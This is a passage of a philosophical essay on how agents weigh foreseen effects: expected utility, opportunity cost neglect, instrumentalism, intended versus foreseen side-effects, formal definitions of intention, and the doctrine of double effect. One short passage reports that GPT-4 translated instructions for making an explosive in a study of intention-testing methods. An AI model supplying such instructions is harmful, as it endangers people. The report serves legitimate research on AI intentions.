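The calculation also gives the value of the remedies. Sealing off the nest before switching on the heater would prevent an expected loss of 4.2 points, so it is worth doing if the trouble to the person is a smaller loss than that. Unlike Bench-Capon and Prakken's method, expected utility compares pursuing the aim with not pursuing it.

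### The same sum in terms of desires

An agent can arrive at these scores without thinking in terms of whole outcomes. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, measures how strongly a desire moves someone to act by multiplying the strength of the desire by how much the action would raise the probability of satisfying it. A strong desire to score can be enough to make a basketball player throw from beyond the halfway line as time runs out, even though the throw raises the probability of scoring very little. Two desires can favour the same action, as when someone drinks whisky for both the taste and the intoxication. Desires can also oppose an action, and the person acts only if the combined force of the desires in favour is greater.

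Adding up these forces gives:

Force for A = Σ S(d) × [P_A(d) − P_0(d)]

S(d) is the strength of desire d, P_A(d) is the probability that the agent will satisfy it by doing A, and P_0(d) is that probability under the baseline. For the electric heater, the desire for warmth contributes 10 × (0.7 − 0) = 7. The desire to avoid a bill contributes 1 × (0 − 1) = −1. The probability that the wasps stay asleep falls from 1 to 0.79, so the desire that they do contributes 20 × (0.79 − 1) = −4.2. The total is 1.8, as before.

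Sinhababu warns against adding desires for means to the total. Someone who wants the stove to light only because they want to be warm does not have two separate desires in favour of lighting it, so counting both would count the warmth twice. He also says that he is explaining how human intentions work, not what makes an action rational. The formula can therefore describe someone who acts badly by their own standards, for instance because a desire is briefly strong. Using it as advice requires the further claim that agents ought to be moved by their desires in these proportions.

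The case for adding that claim is that what actually happens satisfies or frustrates a desire, whatever the agent was trying to do. Piper, in *A Refutation of Anscombe's Thesis*, separates desiring an effect from intending it. A smoker might desire an effect without intending it, longing to stop so desperately that they would welcome a stroke that ended the craving, yet lacking the resolve to do anything about it. Someone else might make a point of greeting their enemies in the corridor every day, intending the greeting but desiring none of its effects, because it makes them feel sick and they know it will do no good. Desire therefore provides a standard for judging all of an action's effects, immediate or remote, whichever of them the agent was aiming at. Piper is concerned with an action's actual effects, but an agent that has yet to act can only use the ones it foresees.

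Weighing every foreseen effect creates a temptation to self-deception that the aim-only view avoids. A person who counts the wasps that a heater might wake can make the heater look better by persuading themselves that there is no nest, while a person who ignores the wasps has no such motive. Jon Elster, in Turner's *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000), allows desires to influence beliefs only indirectly, by affecting how much trouble an agent takes to gather information. The more a person would hate to wake the wasps, the more reason they have to look behind the boards, but this should not affect what they expect to find there.

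### When values do not add up

So far the value of each outcome has been the sum of the values of its parts: 10 for warmth, −1 for the bill and −20 for the wasps. This is convenient, but neither Savage's formula nor Jeffrey's requires it, because both attach utilities to whole outcomes.

Suppose the wasps would drive the person out into the snow. They would then get no benefit from the warmth, so it would be wrong to credit the outcome with 10 points for it. A warm hut full of wasps, heated by electricity, is now worth −21 rather than −11. The heater's expected utility becomes:

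0.21 × (−21) + 0.49 × 9 + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3

The three terms are for a warm hut with wasps, a warm hut without wasps and a hut that stays cold. Leaving the hut cold is now the best option, only because the person has noticed that two of the effects interact. The probabilities and the separate values of warmth, a bill and wasps are the same as before.

In 1965 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn worked out a test for whether an agent may value effects separately. The agent compares two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives either a warm hut with the wasps awake or a cold hut with the wasps asleep. The second gives either a warm hut with the wasps asleep or a cold hut with the wasps awake. Both gambles offer an even chance of warmth and of waking wasps, so an agent whose values add up will be indifferent between them. An agent whom the wasps would drive outdoors will prefer the second, because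 only that gamble offers a chance to enjoy the warmth.

G. E. Moore argued for a more general version of this point in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and called such wholes organic unities. Even if one rejects his view of intrinsic value, lists of pros and cons face a difficulty, because an agent using one is encouraged to score each item separately and can't see on the list how the items interact.

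People also sometimes value the same money more when they think of it separately. The economist Richard Thaler found that people judged losing $200 and getting $25 to be more attractive than losing $175. Both leave a person equally well off, so the values seem not to add up here only because of how the outcomes are described. The person fleeing from the wasps is not inconsistent in this way, because their two outcomes really do differ.

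A harder case is the agent for whom one value comes before all others. Elster represents Weber's value-rational agent by *lexicographic* preferences, which work like alphabetical order. The agent compares its options on the chief value and looks at anything else only to break a tie. No amount of warmth can then make up for any smoke at the neighbour's, so neither −4 nor any other finite number describes the smoke correctly. Such an agent can weigh effects in a sense, but it cannot trade them off. When outcomes are uncertain, someone who puts the neighbour's safety absolutely first would also have to refuse the electric heater, because wiring occasionally starts a fire, and might have to refuse almost everything else. People who describe a value as absolute seldom live like that, which suggests that they give it a very large weight, or that they are thinking of a rule about what they may do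 rather than a value to promote.

### What the agent gives up

Economists call the value of the best alternative given up the *opportunity cost* of a choice. In the hut, the electricity bill matters only because the person could have spent the money on something else, so its −1 already stands for a forgone alternative. If the neighbour would also have lent the person a warm spare room, and a night there is worth 3 points, then the heater's 1.8 is a poor result even though it beats a cold hut. An agent can handle this by adding the spare room to its list of options. Subtracting the 3 points from the heater's score as well would count the loss twice.

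All this assumes that people think of the alternative, but Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009) suspected in *Opportunity Cost Neglect* that they often don't. One of the researchers had spent nearly an hour trying to choose between a $1,000 stereo and a $700 one when the salesman asked whether he would rather have the more expensive stereo, or the cheaper one and $300 worth of CDs. He immediately bought the cheaper one. He could work out the $300 difference himself, but hadn't thought of it as money to spend on something else.

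In their first experiment, 150 students at Arizona State University imagined finding a film they had long wanted on sale for $14.99. Half of them chose between buying and not buying it. For the others, the second option was to keep the $14.99 for other purchases. This wording added no information, since not buying the film means keeping the money, but the share willing to buy fell from 75% to 55%. The effect also appeared with real purchases, though only at the edge of statistical significance. The researchers paid 88 students $10 each and offered them a choice between an insulated mug for $10 and a plain one for $3.99. Mentioning that the plain mug would leave $6.01 to spend on something else raised the share choosing it from 40% to 60%.

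Frederick and colleagues tested whether the extra words only made the price difference look bigger. They gave 110 business students a choice between a $700 and a $1,000 stereo, worded in one of three ways. With plain prices, 59% chose the cheaper stereo. When the description added that the cheaper stereo would leave them $300, 82% chose it. When it said instead that they would have to spend $300 more for the better one, 51% chose the cheaper stereo, which was not significantly different from the plain version. The wording had an effect only when it presented the $300 as money they would still have. In another experiment, some students first listed things they would like to buy for about $20, in what looked like an unrelated survey. Of these students, 47% then chose the cheaper of two phones, compared with 30% of the other students.

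Thinking harder about the choice didn't help people remember what else they could do with the money. Among 235 Yale students, some had to list the advantages and disadvantages of each stereo before choosing, while others just chose. Mentioning the leftover cash had about the same effect on both groups. The share choosing the cheaper stereo rose from 70% to 86% among those who made lists and from 66% to 87% among those who didn't. Only 13% of the listers wrote down anything else they might buy when the description left out the leftover cash, compared with 30% when it was mentioned. An agent that resolves to weigh everything it foresees can evidently do so with care and still leave out an effect that it would recognise at once if somebody mentioned it.

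Sinhababu's account of desire offers one explanation. Desires direct attention to whatever is relevant to satisfying them, so a person may know enough to work out how to get into their house without a key but not work it out until they are locked out. Similarly, a shopper looking at stereos has an active desire for a stereo. They also want CDs, but nothing has triggered that desire.

Plantinga (2015) found that people with little money were no better at this, even though they have to give up something they need for nearly everything they buy. Across five experiments, reminders influenced poor participants as much as rich ones. However, *Opportunity cost neglect*, a statistical review by Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2025), cites some studies that found no neglect, and one in which older people became more likely to spend after a reminder.

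These experiments test whether people weigh forgone alternatives, not whether they should. They don't establish that the reminded students chose better, since a reminder might lead someone to give the leftover money too much weight. But the two wordings describe the same options, so a group that weighed every foreseen effect would have answered both alike. The results also count against a less demanding version of the view, on which an agent need only weigh the effects that occur to it, because what occurs to it may depend on how a salesman words the question. How long an agent should keep looking for further effects, and whether it could ever finish the full calculation, are separate questions.

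### Effects the agent does not care about

The smoke has counted against the stove because the person at the hut minds it. Suppose instead that they know the smoke will make the neighbour cough all night, but they don't mind and would give up nothing to prevent it. Do they have any reason to take it into account?

Instrumentalism implies that an effect gives an agent no reason to act or to refrain if it bears on none of the agent's desires. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines the doctrine as the view that a choice of means can be more or less rational but an end cannot. On this view, all desires supply reasons, and nothing else does. Fehige imagines a man who correctly believes that taking an aspirin would satisfy no desire he has, has had or ever will have. If he asked why he should take it, there would be no reason to give him.

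This excludes less than it seems to, because Fehige defines desire broadly. Roughly, a person desires something if they would be pleased to picture it fully and vividly, or pained to picture the opposite, even if they aren't picturing it now. A plumber absorbed in fixing a tap still loves his children. Similarly, someone lighting a stove may care about the neighbour's lungs without thinking about them, if vividly picturing the neighbour coughing would be painful. The person also doesn't have to notice the effect when it happens. Suppose a writer struggles through her last months to finish a book that she wants people to read, and someone throws the typescript away as soon as she dies. Fehige thinks that he has harmed her, because she wanted readers, not just the belief that she would have them.

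Fehige also counts past and future desires, though he calls this a simplification. Counting past desires matters a good deal for end-effects, many of which arrive when the agent no longer wants what they wanted at the time. It also means that a person's wish for the neighbour to have clean air remains frustrated even after they give it up. Otherwise, if satisfying desires is all that matters, the easiest way to deal with the smoke might be to stop minding it, and Fehige does recommend giving up desires that only bring frustration.

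Instrumentalists can still criticise an aim for its effects on a person's other desires. Philosophers have imagined people who want to count blades of grass, own a saucer of mud or drink paint. According to Fehige, none of these desires is irrational in itself. But the paint drinker probably also wants to live, and should consider all of their desires when deciding. This is an application of the view that every foreseen effect should be weighed, because the objection to drinking paint is based on its other effects.

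Some critics think reason can do more with ends than this. Henry Richardson describes a politician who plans to help homeless people in order to impress voters. As he thinks the plan over, he sees how appalling their condition is and comes to want to help whether or not it wins him the election. Richardson concludes that the politician has gained a new end by deliberating. Fehige replies that he has discovered an end he already had, and asks in what sense people wanted something if a closer look is enough to make them stop wanting it. Fehige points out that the dispute hardly matters for the choice itself, since both he and Richardson would tell the politician to help.

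Elijah Millgram's objection, which Fehige also discusses, has more practical force. Millgram argues that people keep encountering new things that can make their existing desires obsolete, so they have to learn from experience what to care about. Fehige answers that what counts is how they would have felt if they had imagined the new thing vividly, however hard that might have been. This may settle which desires a person has, but it gives little help to someone deciding whether to have a first child, who has to put a value on an end-effect they may be unable to picture until it happens.

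Derek Parfit gave a sharper case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his pains and pleasures just as other people do, except that he is indifferent to anything he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Although he foresees the agony without caring about it, it is hard to believe that he has no reason to avoid it. Fehige developed his theory for pleasure, but it can be extended to answer this case. To imagine a pleasant state properly, one has to feel something of it, so imagining it is pleasant, which by Fehige's definition means one desires the state. If the same holds for pain, the man does want to avoid Tuesday's agony and would discover this by imagining it. This answer works only because it denies that Parfit's man is possible as described.

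It is less clear that it helps the neighbour, since some people could imagine the coughing in full detail and feel nothing. Bentham and Sidgwick would still count the smoke against the stove, because for them the neighbour's suffering matters, not the person's feelings about it. Their calculation has the same form as the one for the hut, but its values come from everyone the action affects. An instrumentalist can agree that the indifferent person treats the neighbour badly, and denies only that this is a mistake in reasoning. Elster draws the same line in discussing someone who sticks a pin in a doll to kill an enemy. The belief that this will work is irrational, but the wish to kill may be immoral without being irrational.

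## The view that intended and merely foreseen effects count differently

Suppose the person at the hut has only the wood stove, and lights it knowing the smoke will reach the neighbour. Suppose someone else lights the same stove hoping the smoke will drive the neighbour out, so that they can take over the neighbour's warm spare room. The neighbour coughs just as much in both cases, so an expected-utility calculation gives the coughing the same weight. On the third view, it should weigh more in the second case, because that person intends the smoke as a means to a warm room, whereas the first person merely foresees it.

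This view combines a psychological claim with a moral one. The psychological claim is that an agent can take an effect into account and go ahead without intending it. The moral claim is that a harm is harder to justify if the agent intends it. The moral claim depends on the psychological one, but someone can accept the psychological claim and still think that intentions make no difference to what an agent may do.

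### Does going ahead make an effect intended?

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick proposed that, for exact moral and legal discussion, people should count as intended every consequence that an agent foresees as certain or probable. He argued this partly because agents are responsible for such consequences, and partly because they plainly choose the unwanted accompaniments of what they want. He could still distinguish the two stove-lighters by their motives. In his example, a man who commits perjury to save a parent's life has a good motive, but his intention is wrong because it includes the perjury.

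Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, instead distinguished intended from merely expected effects by the role intentions play in planning and action. People plan ahead to coordinate their later actions, and an intention is typically part of such a plan. Bratman imagines that he intends to run a marathon and expects to wear down his sneakers in the process. He also intends to get to the track by nine, as a means to running. Because of this intention, he has to work out how to get there. The intention also rules out any other plan that would make him late, and on the morning of the race it guides him towards the track. His expectation about the sneakers does none of these things. He doesn't look for ways to wear them down or check that they are wearing, and he could adopt a plan that spared them without changing his mind about anything.

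The same test distinguishes the two people at the hut. If the wind turns and carries the smoke away from the neighbour's house, the person who wants only a warm hut is relieved, while the person who wants the spare room has a new problem and may put damp wood on the fire.

Bratman's best-known example comes from his book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), in a passage that Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces. Terror Bomber attacks a school in order to kill the children and terrorise the enemy's population. Strategic Bomber attacks a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will also kill the children in the school next door. He has worried a lot about the children but concluded that destroying the plant matters more. Suppose each bomber then considers a troop movement that would help the war effort but lead the enemy to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber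 has to reject it because it would spoil his plan, but Strategic Bomber has no such reason.

Bratman answers Sidgwick's point about responsibility by separating what people intend from what they do intentionally. If the sneakers are a family heirloom, and the runner notices as he runs that he is ruining them, he ruins them intentionally, although he never intended to. Bratman thinks people use "intentionally" partly to pick out what an agent is responsible for, whereas they use "intends" to explain and predict what the agent will do. If they also called the damage to the sneakers intended, they would credit the runner with an intention that doesn't affect his planning or his conduct. Sidgwick's argument therefore supports holding the agent responsible for the effect, but it doesn't show that the agent intended it.

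Bratman also has an argument for this separation that doesn't involve side-effects. Someone plays two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The player knows that the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both targets. Trying for both is still sensible, because it raises the chance of hitting one. If the player hits the first target through skill, they hit it intentionally. But if that required intending to hit it, the player must also have intended to hit the second target, since they tried for both in the same way. They would then have intended two things they knew to be incompatible, which is irrational, but the way they played was not irrational.

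Paul (2011), in *Deviant Formal Causation*, adapts an example from Anscombe's *Intention* to show that an agent's knowledge of what it is doing can't settle what it intends. Two gardeners pump water into a house's supply, knowing that the water is poisoned and that the people inside will drink it. One wants to kill them because they are a gang of evil politicians. The other doesn't care about that and only wants to earn his pay. The gardeners move in the same way and know the same things about what they are doing, so a theory that equates intention with this kind of knowledge implies that they intend the same things. Paul mentions that defenders of such theories could accept this and hold, like Sidgwick, that people intend everything they foresee. But then they would need another explanation for why only one gardener would be disappointed if somebody cleaned the water.

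### Deciding on an effect without intending it

Bratman's view leads to a puzzle, which Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, sets out as three claims:

- *Rational Side Effects:* a fully rational agent can foresee an important side-effect of its action without intending it.
- *Holistic Decisions:* if a fully rational agent considers an important side-effect while deliberating and decides to act anyway, it decides to bring about the side-effect too.
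- *Decision-to-Intention:* an agent intends whatever it decides to do.

Each claim sounds plausible, but they cannot all be true. If deciding to light the stove includes deciding to send smoke next door, and people intend whatever they decide to do, then the person intends to send the smoke there. Sidgwick's usage amounts to rejecting the first claim. Most philosophers would rather reject one of the others.

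Gilbert Harman and Stewart Goetz reject Holistic Decisions. In *Change in View* (1986), Harman argues that a decision should contain only an end and the means to it. The agent can keep track of side-effects in its beliefs, so including them in the decision too would waste mental effort. Goetz argues that a decision includes only what the agent sees as a reason for acting, so a welcome side-effect may be part of the decision but an unwelcome one is not.

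Rozeboom replies that a decision also has to settle what to do, which requires accepting the costs. He imagines a father who can't both go to a job interview and pick up his child from school. The father decides to go to the interview, but the choice makes him so uncomfortable that he treats leaving the child at school as something he predicts rather than decides. Rozeboom thinks the father hasn't fully made up his mind. People who discover a serious cost after deciding often have to reconsider. If believing that a cost exists were enough to accept it, the discovery couldn't make them reconsider, because they would accept the cost as soon as they learned of it.

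Harman might answer that a newly discovered cost unsettles people because they haven't weighed it yet, and that once they have, a belief about it is enough. But he and Rozeboom disagree only about whether a cost the agent has already considered belongs in its decision or just in its beliefs. So even if Harman is right, not intending a side-effect doesn't excuse an agent for failing to consider it.

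Bratman and Rozeboom both keep Holistic Decisions and reject Decision-to-Intention, but they explain the difference between decisions and intentions in different ways. Bratman holds that a clear-headed agent chooses between whole scenarios, side-effects included, because otherwise it might notice each cost separately and never consider them together. The agent can intend less than the whole scenario because it may have personal policies that conflict with intending part of it. Strategic Bomber, for example, may have a policy of never aiming to kill children.

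Rozeboom objects that this explains only the cases in which the agent has a suitable policy. An ordinary person can light a stove without intending the smoke, even if he has no policy about smoke. Rozeboom therefore looks for an explanation in deliberation itself. For example, an employee is wondering whether to ask her supervisor for the Fourth of July off so that she can watch her son march in a parade. She notices that her request would also distract the supervisor from her colleagues' poor work. She might even be glad of that, but it isn't why she is considering the request. Rozeboom concludes that deliberating about an action involves a conditional intention. The employee intends to ask for the day off in order to see the parade, if she decides to ask. When she decides to ask, the condition is met and she has an ordinary intention with the same content.

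On this account, the person at the hut starts with a conditional intention that, if they decide to light the stove, they will light it to get warm. They then consider the smoke and decide to put up with it. This makes the smoke part of their decision but not their intention, because it wasn't in the conditional intention. Rozeboom explains that intending the smoke too would only make more work, since an agent that intends an effect has to keep watching for further steps needed to produce it.

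### Intending one thing rather than another

Peet objects in *Contrastive Intentions* that deliberation about action ends in an intention, much as deliberation about facts ends in a belief, which Rozeboom has to deny. He also doubts that accepting a side-effect takes less mental effort than intending it. People allow exceptions to Bratman's policies, and someone who knowingly breaks a policy is still inconsistent even if they don't intend the breach.

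In Peet's example, a billionaire pays a man called Ben to fill a house with poisonous gas. After he has started pumping, Ben discovers a family inside. He doesn't want to kill anyone, but he won't get the money if he stops, so he carries on. Most people say he didn't intend to kill the family, although they agree that he killed them intentionally. Yet it sounds right to say that Ben intended to kill the family *rather than stop pumping*, and wrong to say that he intended to kill them *rather than let them live*. If he had found a way to fill the house and spare the family, he could have taken it without giving up anything he had resolved to do.

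Peet concludes that intending, like preferring, relates an agent to an action and an alternative. He compares this to recognising someone. A person may be able to tell that they are looking at George Bush rather than Janet Jackson, but not whether they are looking at Bush or a comedian who impersonates him. Similarly, Ben has settled whether to kill the family or stop pumping, but he hasn't committed himself to their deaths over every alternative. Peet can then keep versions of all three of Rozeboom's claims. Ben both decides and intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but he doesn't intend to kill them over every alternative.

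This also fits the stove case. The person intends to send smoke next door rather than spend the night in the cold, but does not intend to send it rather than heat the hut cleanly. Whether this solves the puzzle or redescribes it depends on what one wanted from the word "intend". On Peet's contrasts, the person who wants the spare room is still committed to smoke over clean heating, while the other person is not. The third view relies on this difference, which Bratman's test was designed to detect.

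### A formal test

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to apply it to a machine. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that an agent that does *a* intends an effect if guaranteeing that effect under some other action *a′* would make *a′* at least as good for the agent as *a*. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so by this definition she intends them to grow.

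In their burning-garage case, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, because he gains nothing from the loss of the car. So he doesn't intend to destroy it, even if he is certain that he will.

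In terms of expected utility, the condition is:

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with the effects Y fixed as *a* would have made them)

Y has to be a minimal set, meaning that the condition fails if anything is removed from it. This allows for agents who act for several reasons at once. In another of their examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and any one of these alone would not be enough to make her give. If all three were guaranteed anyway, keeping the money would be just as attractive, so she intends all three. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list, but she doesn't intend to receive the newsletter, because Y doesn't need to include it.

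The hut example illustrates how this approach treats side-effects and end-effects. Using the electric heater has an expected utility of 1.8. The alternative is to leave the heater off but have one of its effects occur with the same probability as if it were on.

| Effect guaranteed with the heater off | Expected utility of leaving it off | At least 1.8? |
|---|---|---|
| The hut gets warm | 0.7 × 10 − 4.2 = 2.8 | yes, so the person intends it |
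| The electricity bill | −1 | no |
| The wasps wake | −4.2 | no |

The person intends the warmth, but not the bill or the waking of the wasps. The first row still includes the wasps' 4.2 points because guaranteed warmth would wake them just as the heater's warmth does, so the person would avoid only the bill. In this test, an end-effect therefore still occurs when the aim is guaranteed, but this doesn't mean that the agent intends it.

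The result depends on which alternative one uses. Lighting the stove has an expected utility of −0.4, which would rise to 3.6 without the smoke, so compared with lighting the stove, the person who uses the heater intends to keep the neighbour's air clean. Ward and colleagues build on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which lets the modeller choose the alternatives for this reason. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but he intends only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents.

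The formal test looks like Peet's view, but it picks out an agent's reasons, while Peet's contrast describes what the agent has committed itself to. The two can therefore disagree about the same comparison. Peet says that Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping. On the formal test he doesn't, because guaranteeing their deaths would not make stopping any more attractive to him.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first define intending to affect something, and then intending a particular outcome. A doctor who performs a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient survives, but doesn't intend the patient's death, even if the patient dies. To get this result, they require an intended outcome to be the best one the action could produce. Ward and colleagues show that this requirement can give the wrong answer. In their example, a recommendation program tries to keep people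 watching, and the outcome it values most is a user falling asleep with the app running, which it cannot influence. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends the user to watch only in that case, whereas under Ward and colleagues' definition it intends only outcomes that it believes it can affect.

Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural version for cases where nobody can inspect an agent's beliefs and values. An observer fixes an effect and sees whether the agent changes what it does. When they told the language model GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", it dropped hints. The hints stopped if the user had already said "banana" but continued if the user had said "apple".

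The method can mislead, however. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the method implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have revealed what the instructions were for, or led the model to prioritize avoiding harm over being helpful. The method is informative only if fixing an effect doesn't change the agent's other beliefs and values.

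### The doctrine of double effect

Establishing that some foreseen effects are unintended doesn't show that the difference matters morally. The best-known principle on which it does is the *doctrine of double effect*, which writers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. Aquinas argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if they intend to save their own life and use no more force than they need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a version by Joseph Mangan from 1949, which allows someone to perform an action with a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

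1. The action is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a sufficiently serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Strategic Bomber can meet all four conditions if the military gain is large enough. Terror Bomber fails the second and third, because the children's deaths are his means of weakening the enemy. Lighting the stove to warm the hut meets the first three, and it meets the fourth if a warm night is a good enough reason to make the neighbour cough. Lighting it to drive the neighbour out fails at least one of the first three, so the fourth need not be considered.

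The doctrine's fourth condition requires an agent to weigh the effects they merely foresee, and many defenders add that the agent must look for a less harmful way to act. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that soldiers must accept extra risk to themselves to reduce the harm they foresee to civilians. On this stricter version, someone who has an electric heater may not be entitled to use the stove, even though they don't intend the smoke.

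In its traditional Catholic form, the doctrine prohibits intentionally killing an innocent person, whatever the benefit. Others treat it as a matter of degree, requiring a larger benefit to justify an intended harm than an equal harm that the agent merely foresees. One could write this as a rule that the benefit must be at least *k* times the harm, where *k* is 1 for foreseen harm and greater than 1 for intended harm, though the doctrine doesn't specify how much greater. If *k* were 3 for intended harm, smoke that the agent merely foresees would require a benefit worth 4 points, but smoke used to drive out the neighbour would require 12.

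Applying the doctrine also requires correct beliefs about what an action will cause. A standard example is a doctor who gives a dying patient morphine to relieve pain, foreseeing that it will hasten death. According to the encyclopedia, specialists agree that such drugs rarely hasten death when doctors use them properly. Doctors who believe otherwise may leave patients in pain to avoid an unlikely side-effect.

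### Harm from the good achieved

Double effect treats a side-effect and an end-effect alike if the agent intends neither. Frances Kamm thinks this misses a moral difference. In 1967 Philippa Foot described a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas, but making the gas releases deadly fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom nobody can move. The staff don't intend to kill the sixth patient, and the fumes do nothing to help the five. Double effect therefore seems to permit making the gas, if saving five lives is a good enough reason. Foot and many others think it would be wrong.

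In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), Kamm contrasts cases of this kind with ones in which the good itself does the harm. Suppose the hospital can cure the five harmlessly, but once they are well and breathing normally, their breath will alter the building's air currents and carry germs to the sixth patient, who will die. Kamm thinks the doctors may cure them. The same number of people die as before, and the doctors again intend no deaths. But the fumes come from something the staff do to save the five, whereas the germs reach the sixth patient because the five are alive and well.

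| How one person dies when doctors save five | Kind of effect | Double effect | Kamm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctors take the person's organs | intended means | forbidden | forbidden |
| Fumes from making the medicine | side-effect | may be permitted | forbidden |
| Germs carried by the five patients' breath | end-effect | may be permitted | may be permitted |

Kamm's explanation concerns how the people stand in relation to each other. Roughly, if the survival of the five itself displaces the sixth patient, then some people live instead of another, but if a mere means of helping them kills the sixth patient, that person has been made subordinate to their needs. This difference might matter little to the sixth patient. A critic can also object that the result depends on how one describes the good. The five patients' later breathing is an effect of the good if the good is that they are cured,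 but part of it if the good is that they live normally again. Under both descriptions the harm doesn't come from a mere means, but in other cases the choice of description may change whether it does.

The difference in remedies gives the distinction some support, since avoiding an end-effect often means giving up the good altogether. It seems harsh to tell five people that they must stay ill because of what their breathing would do. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Foot's hospital may have no other way to save its patients, and refusing to make the gas then also means letting five people die.

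Kamm's principle is about goods large enough to outweigh a serious harm, so the wasps at the hut still matter. If they would sting the neighbour, a warm night is a poor reason to wake them, even though the warmth itself is what wakes them. Her view also conflicts with von Wright's, which holds that an agent may never harm others merely because it can't reach its end otherwise. Someone who accepts Kamm's judgements should give a harmful side-effect more weight than an equally harmful end-effect, but little other reason has been offered for doing so.

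### How close is too close?

A persistent objection to double effect, which philosophers call the *problem of closeness*, is that a narrow enough description can make almost any harm look unintended. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that Terror Bomber doesn't strictly need the children to die. He needs the enemy to believe they are dead until the war is over, and his plan would still have worked if they came back to life afterwards. If so, their deaths are a foreseen side-effect of making them seem dead, and the doctrine no longer condemns him.

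The formal test has the same problem. If the model has a single variable for the children's deaths, and the enemy's despair depends on it, then Terror Bomber intends the deaths. But the modeller could instead use separate variables for whether the children are dead and whether they seem dead, and make the enemy's despair depend only on the second. Guaranteeing the deaths without the appearance then wouldn't help Terror Bomber, so he doesn't intend them. The mathematics is the same in both models and doesn't determine which one to use.

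Warren Quinn replied by changing the doctrine. He asked whether an agent harms people by deliberately involving them in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose. Terror Bomber involves the children in this way, even if he only needs them to seem dead. Strategic Bomber doesn't, because his plan would work just as well if the school were empty. Quinn called Terror Bomber's kind of conduct *direct agency* and thought it needed more justification than Strategic Bomber's, though it might sometimes be permissible.

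This deals with Bennett's case, but it makes other traditional examples harder to explain. When a soldier throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades, defenders of double effect usually say that he merely foresees his death. But Shelly Kagan observes that if somebody else pushed the soldier onto the grenade, everyone would say that the person who pushed him intended the harm. On Quinn's account, the heroic soldier uses his own body for his purpose too. His act must then be admirable for some other reason, such as that he chose the sacrifice himself.

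Another difficulty is that moral opinions may influence what people call intended. In experiments, the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are readier to say that someone brought about a side-effect intentionally when they disapprove of it. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who turns a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Readers may feel that this person intended the workman's death, although they would not say so if the trolley had been heading for five people. If people first judge the act and only then decide what the agent intended, the intention can't be what justifies their judgement. But this is evidence about how people use words such as "intended". A test such as Bratman's, based on what the agent would do if the harm could be avoided, gives the same result in both trolley cases if both agents would gladly spare the workman.

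In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci doubts that the example of the two bombers can support the doctrine at all, because the usual story leaves out too much about their circumstances and states of mind. Readers may judge the bombers differently because they imagine other differences between them, such as that Terror Bomber will attack more schools if the first raid fails.

### May a pilot drop the bombs?

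The most serious objection is that although the bombers have different intentions, this does not affect what they may do. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a pilot who has orders to bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and who asks whether he may do it. It would be very odd to tell him that he may drop the bombs if he intends to destroy the factory but not if he intends to kill the children. He would have to examine his own intentions to use that answer, when his question was about the war, the factory and the hospital.

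Sidgwick had noticed a related difficulty. A person can resolve to aim at an end, he wrote, but can't at the same time resolve not to aim at another end that they desire and expect the same action to promote. A prosecutor who hates a guilty man can refrain from insulting him or taking unfair advantage of him. But if duty requires the same prosecution that malice recommends, the prosecutor can't decide to prosecute from duty alone. Sidgwick thought it would be absurd to conclude that the prosecutor should let the man go. If he is right, an agent can often comply with a rule about intentions only by giving up an action that is otherwise the right one.

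T. M. Scanlon develops the objection in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He distinguishes whether an action is permissible from whether the agent decided on it in the right way. Intentions bear directly on the second question but usually only indirectly on the first, for instance as evidence of what the agent will do next. Scanlon can still condemn ordinary terror bombing, because destroying a military target can sometimes justify killing civilians but frightening the survivors can't, whatever the pilot intends. On his view, if a raid is justified because it destroys a factory, a pilot who carries it out in order to kill children still acts permissibly, though for a terrible reason.

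Defenders of double effect can reply that an intention covers more than a single movement. If the hospital is evacuated before the raid, the pilot who wants to kill children will look for them elsewhere. Advising him about his intention therefore means advising him about a whole plan, including what to do if things change. This reply is convincing for plans still under way, but much weaker for a single act that leaves nothing to adjust. Scanlon can also accept it, since it implies that the intention matters because of the later actions it leads to.

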